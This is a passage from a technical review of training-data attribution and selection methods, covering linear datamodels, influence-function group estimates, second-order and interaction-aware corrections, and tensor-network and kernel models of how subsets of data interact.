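DsDm, which Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry introduced in 2024, uses linear datamodels to choose pretraining data. It estimates a weight for every candidate document on each target example in a sample, averages each document's weights over the targets, and keeps the documents predicted to lower the loss most. For fixed weights, this gives the training set of a given size with the lowest predicted loss. Fitting the weights by retraining would take too much compute, so DsDm estimates them with TRAK, usually on a smaller model.

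Khaddaj and colleagues used it to select data for a 760-million-parameter model from a pool of 160 billion tokens. The selected data gave much higher accuracy than random data on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The gain didn't shrink until the model used to estimate the weights took about a quarter of the large model's training compute.

These gains show that the weights are useful, but weights can be useful even when they poorly predict how outcomes differ between random subsets. For example, if the true effects are additive, and the estimated and true weights are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.2, choosing documents by the estimates achieves 20 per cent of the improvement that perfect weights would bring. The same estimates explain only 4 per cent of the variance between random subsets. That 20 per cent can be a large improvement when the pool is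 much larger than the training set.

Selection also produces training sets unlike the random subsets for which linear weights might be accurate. In the earlier example, the duplicates A and B each have a weight of 2 and the separate example C has a weight of 1, with higher outputs being better. Selecting the two highest-weighted examples gives A and B, with an output of 4, while either duplicate together with C would have given 5. Selecting web pages by fixed weights could likewise fill the training set with many versions of the same useful text.

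### Predicting from proportions

A coarser approach divides the corpus into a few sources, such as web pages, code and books, and predicts the loss from the proportion of each. This reduces the number of unknowns from millions to perhaps a few dozen, so researchers can fit the regression to real pretraining runs of small models.

If the training set always has the same size and each document has a fixed weight, a source contributes its proportion times the average weight of its documents, so the expected loss must be linear in the proportions. A curved relationship is therefore evidence against fixed weights over that range of mixtures, but a linear relationship wouldn't establish that individual documents have fixed weights, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in the average.

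RegMix (Liu et al., 2024) fits such regressions to several hundred very small models trained on different mixtures. Boosted decision trees, which can represent curves and interactions, ranked new mixtures more accurately than a linear regression did.

Fixed weights can work on random subsets even when they fail to predict the effects of deliberate changes in the data mixture. Suppose a source's share q of the corpus changes a test loss according to 2 + 0.5q^(−0.2), an invented curve with diminishing returns. Raising the share from 1 to 2 per cent lowers the loss by 0.16, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent lowers it by only 0.002. No single weight per document can describe both changes. But in a corpus of 80 million documents, a source with a 1 per cent share has 800,000, and a random half of the corpus contains 400,000 of them, give or take about 450. Over so narrow a range the curve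 is almost exactly straight, so fixed weights can describe it well.

### The missing pretraining experiment

None of these studies fits a linear datamodel to individual documents by repeatedly pretraining a language model on random subsets. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that one training run of a 125-million-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and their pool had 80 million examples. At six runs per weight, the ratio in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, fitting a datamodel to that pool would require 480 million runs and about 10²⁷ operations, some 125,000 times their estimate for training one model with eight billion parameters.

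An experiment with groups of documents would be much more practical. With the pool divided into 1,000 groups, six runs per weight would mean 6,000 runs, or about 1.6 times the compute for that one larger model. The effects of groups would also be easier to detect than those of single documents. Researchers could use the fit to test whether fixed weights predict the effect of removing whole groups, but not to determine how each group's effect divides among its documents.

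## Tests designed to find interactions

Random subsets of a large training set seldom leave out every example in a redundant group, so researchers have also tested for interactions more directly. Some remove related examples together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Others divide the data into a few large groups, train on many combinations of them, and check whether a model with interaction terms predicts the results of new combinations better than one with only a fixed weight for each group.

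### Removing similar examples together

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, deliberately chose groups that should make additive predictions fail. They trained logistic regression on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each dataset, ranging from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value, formed a cluster or came from one class. Others consisted of the examples with the largest positive or negative influence on a test example. The researchers added up the influence functions of each group's members, then retrained without the group.

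The sums ranked the groups surprisingly well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Part of that correlation must come from the hundredfold range of group sizes, because large groups tend to have large effects. The sums were usually too small, sometimes by a wide margin.

A special case shows why. Suppose the training set contains several identical copies of an example, and the output is the model's raw score on the target. Let i be the influence of one copy, and h the share of the curvature in that example's direction that one copy supplies. Using the Newton step, Koh and colleagues show that removing m copies changes the score by about

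m·i / (1 − m·h)

while the additive prediction is m·i. If ten copies together supply 90 per cent of the curvature, h is 0.09:

| Copies removed | Additive prediction | Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

The numbers are multiples of i. The additive prediction is nearly right for one copy but too small by a factor of ten for all ten copies, because by then little other data constrains the model in that direction.

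If m·h were the same for every group, the sums would all be too small by the same factor and the groups would still be ranked correctly. Koh and colleagues built synthetic datasets where m·h varied, and the sums correlated only weakly with the actual effects, even though each removed group consisted of copies of a single point. With other synthetic groups, the sum sometimes had the wrong sign. They couldn't explain why the sums tracked the actual effects so much better on real datasets, and they left neural networks as an open question.

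Another test used groups that already existed in the data. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each crowdworker's examples form a group. The summed influences of each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effects of removing them. For the most prolific worker, who wrote 35,000 examples, the sum predicted that the model would do better without them, and retraining confirmed this.

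### Second-order corrections

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) keeps the second-order term in the expansion of the trained parameters. This term is of order m²/n² for a group of m out of n training examples, so it is negligible for a single example but not for a group that is a large share of the data. The correction depends on how much the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole training set, so it is zero for a perfectly representative group.

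For logistic regression on MNIST with half the training set removed, the extra term raised the correlation with retraining results by more than 55 per cent. For deep networks, neither the plain sums nor the sums with the extra term gave good estimates.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, take the curvature from the target instead. They assume that removing example i shifts the parameters by a fixed amount uᵢ/n, and that these shifts add up. But the loss on the target example is a curved function of the parameters, so its changes do not add up. For a group S, they predict a change of

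(the sum of the influences) + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ

where i and j run over the group and H_f contains the second derivatives of the target's loss. A pair contributes a large positive term if both examples push the model in directions that affect the target in the same way. In logistic regression, similar examples with the same label are redundant, whereas similar examples with different labels are complementary because together they locate the boundary between the classes.

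Heo and colleagues compared this estimate with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, including a ResNet-9. In all six, the estimate ranked the effects of groups better than plain sums did. They also used it to choose instruction-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On five of seven tasks, it beat the other selection methods they tested. Selecting by plain influence did worse than choosing at random. On small models, selecting by plain influence gave examples from only a few classes, much as selecting by fixed weights gave both duplicates and left out the separate example C.

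The two corrections account for different interactions. In logistic regression, the raw score is linear in the parameters, so H_f and the term from Heo and colleagues are both zero, yet the example with ten copies shows that the raw score can be far from additive. The loss can also be non-additive even when the parameter shifts add up exactly, so some of the improvement that Heo and colleagues found may come from using an output that saturates.

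### Questions that need several facts

Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has learned k facts, and that each fact is in a different training group. Write the output as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It is 1 only if every one of the k groups is present, so

f = z₁z₂…zₖ

This is an interaction of order k. No combination of lower-order terms can reproduce it, because every subset function has only one expansion in products of the inclusion variables. Heidari and colleagues prove the general version for a weighted average over many questions. In that average, the highest order is the largest number of groups that any question requires, because positive weights can't cancel one another.

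Redundant sources raise the order further. If three interchangeable groups contain the same fact, the model learns it unless all three are missing, so the outcome is 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃). For a question that needs two such facts, the outcome is the product of two of these expressions, which contains a term in all six groups.

The order doesn't determine how badly fixed weights fail, because that also depends on how much of the data the subsets keep. This is the share of variance that the best fixed weights explain:

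| Groups involved | All needed, half kept | All needed, nine tenths kept | Any one enough, half kept | Any one enough, nine tenths kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 95% | 67% | 18% |
| 3 | 43% | 90% | 43% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 27% | 85% | 27% | 0.4% |

When most of the training data is kept, the retrained model seldom lacks more than one of the facts it needs. A linear model's fixed weights therefore predict well for complementary facts, but very badly for redundant sources, whose removal has an effect only when all of them are missing.

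### A reasoning task with 24 groups

Heidari and colleagues built a task that contains both kinds of interaction. A small transformer learns relations that each add a fixed number modulo 31, and must then chain three of them. For example, starting from 2 and adding 4, 7 and 3 gives 6, 13 and 16. Each of ten test sequences needs two relations from the removable groups and a third that is always available. Three of the 24 groups teach each removable relation. The output is the log-probability of the correct final answer, averaged over 31 starting numbers.

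They trained a transformer from scratch on each of 1,024 random combinations of groups, out of nearly 17 million, and fitted several models to the results. Two of these were *tensor networks*, which represent high-order interactions with few numbers. One kind adds up a small number R of products, each of the form

(a₁ + b₁z₁)(a₂ + b₂z₂)…(a₂₄ + b₂₄z₂₄)

A single product, when multiplied out, contains interactions of every order up to 24, but it has only 48 adjustable numbers. A model with a separate coefficient for every pair needs 276 for the pairs alone. The other kind, a *tensor train*, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one per group, whose entries depend on whether that group is present.

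The table gives the squared error on 256 new combinations as a share of the variance in outcomes. The last two columns give the typical error, in nats, when predicting the effect of a removal from the full training set:

| Model | 256 runs | 512 runs | 1,024 runs | Removing all sources of a relation | Removing one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 0.972 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
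| Linear | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 | 1.18 |
| All pairs | 0.626 | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| Sum of products | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 | 0.78 |
| Tensor train | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 | 0.56 |

The linear model stops improving early. If the output were 1 when both relations are present and 0 otherwise, the best fixed weights would leave an error of 0.60 over random halves, so the linear model's 0.669 is probably close to the limit. Each model in the table also includes a curve for the number of groups, so the linear one is slightly more flexible than a linear datamodel. Noise can't explain the linear model's errors, because the tensor train predicts the same outcomes with a tenth of the error.

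Increasing the number of runs from 256 to 1,024 didn't help the linear model predict the removal of a whole relation either. Its error went from 2.56 to 2.74. Removing a single group changes almost nothing, because the same relation can still be learned from two others. The linear model wrongly predicts a loss in this case, while a model that uses only the number of groups does as well as the tensor train.

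These results show how badly fixed weights can fail, but not how often they do, because real sources overlap less exactly than these groups. Groups that teach the same relation contain identical examples, which the training set includes only once, however many of the groups are present.

The linear fit was still useful for choosing data. Heidari and colleagues used each model to pick the best three groups for each test sequence, then retrained on those groups. With 1,024 runs, the linear model and the tensor train each picked groups that covered both relations for eight of the ten sequences. Random choices would succeed about 9 per cent of the time. Models with terms for pairs and triples of groups got all ten right, although their predictions were much less accurate than the tensor train's. This comparison used a single random seed, so small differences between the models mean little.

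### Fine-tuned language models

A second experiment used Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned it on documents that link five sports with five kinds of music. Each sport and each kind of music had its own removable group of four documents, and 80 background documents were always present. They ran 96 fine-tunes, covering 88 different combinations of the ten groups, and measured how well each model predicted the log-probabilities of held-out combinations:

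| Model | Held-out R² | Standard deviation over 15 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 | 0.048 |
| Linear plus all pairs | 0.565 | 0.109 |
| One sum-of-products model | 0.668 | 0.084 |
| Average of several such models | 0.734 | 0.061 |

R² is the share of variance explained. The 15 splits divide the same fine-tunes into fitting and test sets in different ways, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the results would vary with new training runs. The single tensor model's lead is about one standard deviation. The lead also depends on the fit's starting point, and choosing the best of eight starting points gave only 0.616.

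The average of several models is more convincing. If an R² of 0.734 is achievable, retraining noise can account for at most about 27 per cent of the variance, yet the linear model leaves 42 per cent unexplained. That model has only ten weights to estimate, so most of the difference probably comes from interactions rather than estimation error. The pairwise model's failure doesn't count against this, because it had to estimate 45 extra coefficients from fewer than 88 combinations. Fixed weights still explain well over half the variance in this task, which Heidari and colleagues chose as a more standard setting than their reasoning experiments.

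The results on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, were mixed. Heidari and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on all 256 combinations of eight groups of training data. They repeated this for six adapter sizes and three seeds, making 4,608 fine-tunes. They gave each method 128 of the combinations and compared its estimates of every group's average effect with the exact values. For the average over all combinations of the other groups, which is what a least-squares weight measures, the median relative error was 0.170 for the linear model, 0.201 for the pairwise model and 0.163 for the tensor train. For Shapley values, the error was 0.123 for a method designed to estimate them and 0.329 for the tensor train. Across all the sample sizes they tried, kernel models and models limited to low-order interactions did better than tensor networks.

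These figures measure how accurately average effects were estimated, not how well outcomes were predicted for new combinations. A linear model can estimate average effects well even when interactions are strong, so the figures provide little evidence about how additive the fine-tuning was.

### Interactions nobody planned

Two other experiments by Heidari and colleagues measure additivity more directly. In one, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-counting method, on AG News divided into ten groups. Training this classifier involves no randomness, so the outcomes contain no noise. With outcomes from half of the 1,024 possible combinations of groups, the linear model had a normalised error of 0.479, compared with 0.014 for a sum of products. Interactions therefore caused nearly half the variance in an ordinary text-classification task.

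The way they divided the data is a likely reason. Each group held articles on a single topic, with three groups for two of the topics and two groups for the other two. More than half of random combinations therefore leave out at least one topic, and the classifier can't recognise a topic it wasn't trained on. Random halves of the individual articles would almost never leave out a topic.

In the other experiment, they trained a model to work out arithmetic expressions step by step on each of the 256 combinations of eight data groups. They tested it at intervals during training, so they could calculate the best fixed weights exactly at each stage. These weights missed about 66 per cent of the variance in accuracy at the peak but about 22 per cent at the end, which shows that how additive a subset function is can change during a single training run. For example, two groups that both contained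 five-operator expressions reinforced each other's effect while the model was first learning to solve such expressions, but were redundant with each other by the end.

### Kernel models

Zhang and colleagues replaced fixed weights with a kernel model, which predicts the outcome for a new subset from the outcomes for subsets that share most of its members. They tried four settings:

- a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with the images divided at random into 50 groups of 1,000
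- a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, with 25 groups of equations
- Qwen3-8B, a language model that received four worked examples in its prompt, chosen from 50
- a reinforcement-learning agent that trained on seven of ten simulated robot tasks

The prompt experiment involves no retraining at all, since only the prompt changes. Here are the prediction errors, with standard deviations over five seeds:

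| Setting | Linear, least squares | Linear, penalised | Pairs | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 ± 0.9 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 ± 1.3 | 2.2 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Examples in a prompt | 0.8 ± 0.2 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Robot tasks | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

Some of the kernel's large apparent lead may reflect poor estimates of the linear weights rather than interactions. The linear models in the two columns both use fixed weights and differ mainly in how they estimate them. In modular arithmetic, adding a penalty removed more than half the error without allowing any interactions. The least-squares model had to estimate 25 weights and a constant from only 40 subsets, so it inevitably fitted a good deal of chance variation.

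The CIFAR-10 result may not involve interactions either. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the scale of the errors, but when they broadened the kernel on the prompt data until it could predict little more than an average, the error settled at about 1.0. If the CIFAR-10 errors use the same scale, the kernel did no better than predicting the average every time, and the linear model did much worse because it overfitted. This would be plausible, because random groups of 1,000 images are nearly interchangeable and leave little variation to predict.

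They also calculated the rank correlation between predictions and the outputs of models trained on new subsets:

| Setting | Linear | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Prompt, film reviews | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Prompt, coin flips | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel's advantage is smaller here, and on the robot tasks fixed weights do nearly as well. The arithmetic and robot experiments each used 50 subsets, 40 for fitting and ten for testing. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues also fitted the models to outcomes they estimated from gradients instead of retraining. These estimates were within about 2.4 per cent of the true outputs on average, but that error could still be large compared with the differences between subsets.

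Fixed weights matched leave-one-out retraining with a correlation of 0.98 for a logistic regression on 455 records from a breast cancer dataset. The weights were fitted to 1,000 subsets of 430 records. The loss had a single minimum, each subset left out only about 5 per cent of the data, and there were more than two training runs for each weight. The arithmetic experiment used a neural network, left out a tenth of the data and had fewer than two runs per weight, so we can't tell how much each difference affected the results.

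### The size of the units

Most experiments that fit non-linear models use between 8 and 50 units, largely to limit computation. A pairwise model for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 would have about 1.25 billion coefficients. But changing the size of the units also changes the subset function and can make interactions appear or disappear.

Suppose 30 training examples state the same fact, and the model knows the fact if at least one of them is present:

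| How the 30 examples are divided | Random halves that lack the fact | Variance due to the fact that fixed weights explain |
|---|---|---|
| all in one group | 1 in 2 | 100% |
| ten in each of three groups | 1 in 8 | 43% |
| 30 separate examples | 1 in about a billion | almost none |

If one group holds every copy of a fact, a single weight describes the group's effect perfectly but hides the redundancy within it. When the copies are split across three groups, the interaction is easy to see. With 30 separate examples, the interaction is as strong as it could be, but random halves of the data never reveal it because practically every half contains the fact.

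A linear datamodel can fit random halves of the training data almost perfectly and still fail completely to predict the effect of deleting every copy of a fact. Suppose 30 training examples state the fact, and the model can learn it from any one of them. Knowing the fact adds 10 to the output, and the rest of the data affects the output additively, with a standard deviation of 1 between random halves. The interaction among the copies then accounts for less than a ten-millionth of the variance. Each copy gets a weight of about 0.00000002, so the datamodel predicts that deleting all 30 will lower the output by less than a millionth, but the output actually drops by 10. More training runs or a better estimator wouldn't help, because these are already the correct least-squares weights for random halves.

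Smaller subsets would reveal the problem. If each example is kept with a probability of 5 per cent, about a fifth of the subsets contain none of the 30 copies. But models trained on so little data may behave quite differently from one trained on the full dataset. A more direct test is to find the copies and near-copies first, group them into clusters, and include or remove whole clusters as well as parts of them.

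Whether real data behave like this depends on how quickly further copies stop mattering. The example is the extreme case, where one copy is enough. If the output instead rises a little with every copy, the regression can detect the copies' effect, because random halves of the data contain different numbers of them. In the 2022 removals of up to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, the summed weights predicted the effects well, which suggests that photographs are closer to this gradual case. A specific fact in a language model's training data could be closer to the extreme case, especially if the output is whether the model answers correctly. None of the language model experiments here tests this by deleting every statement of a fact and comparing the result with a sum of weights fitted to individual documents.
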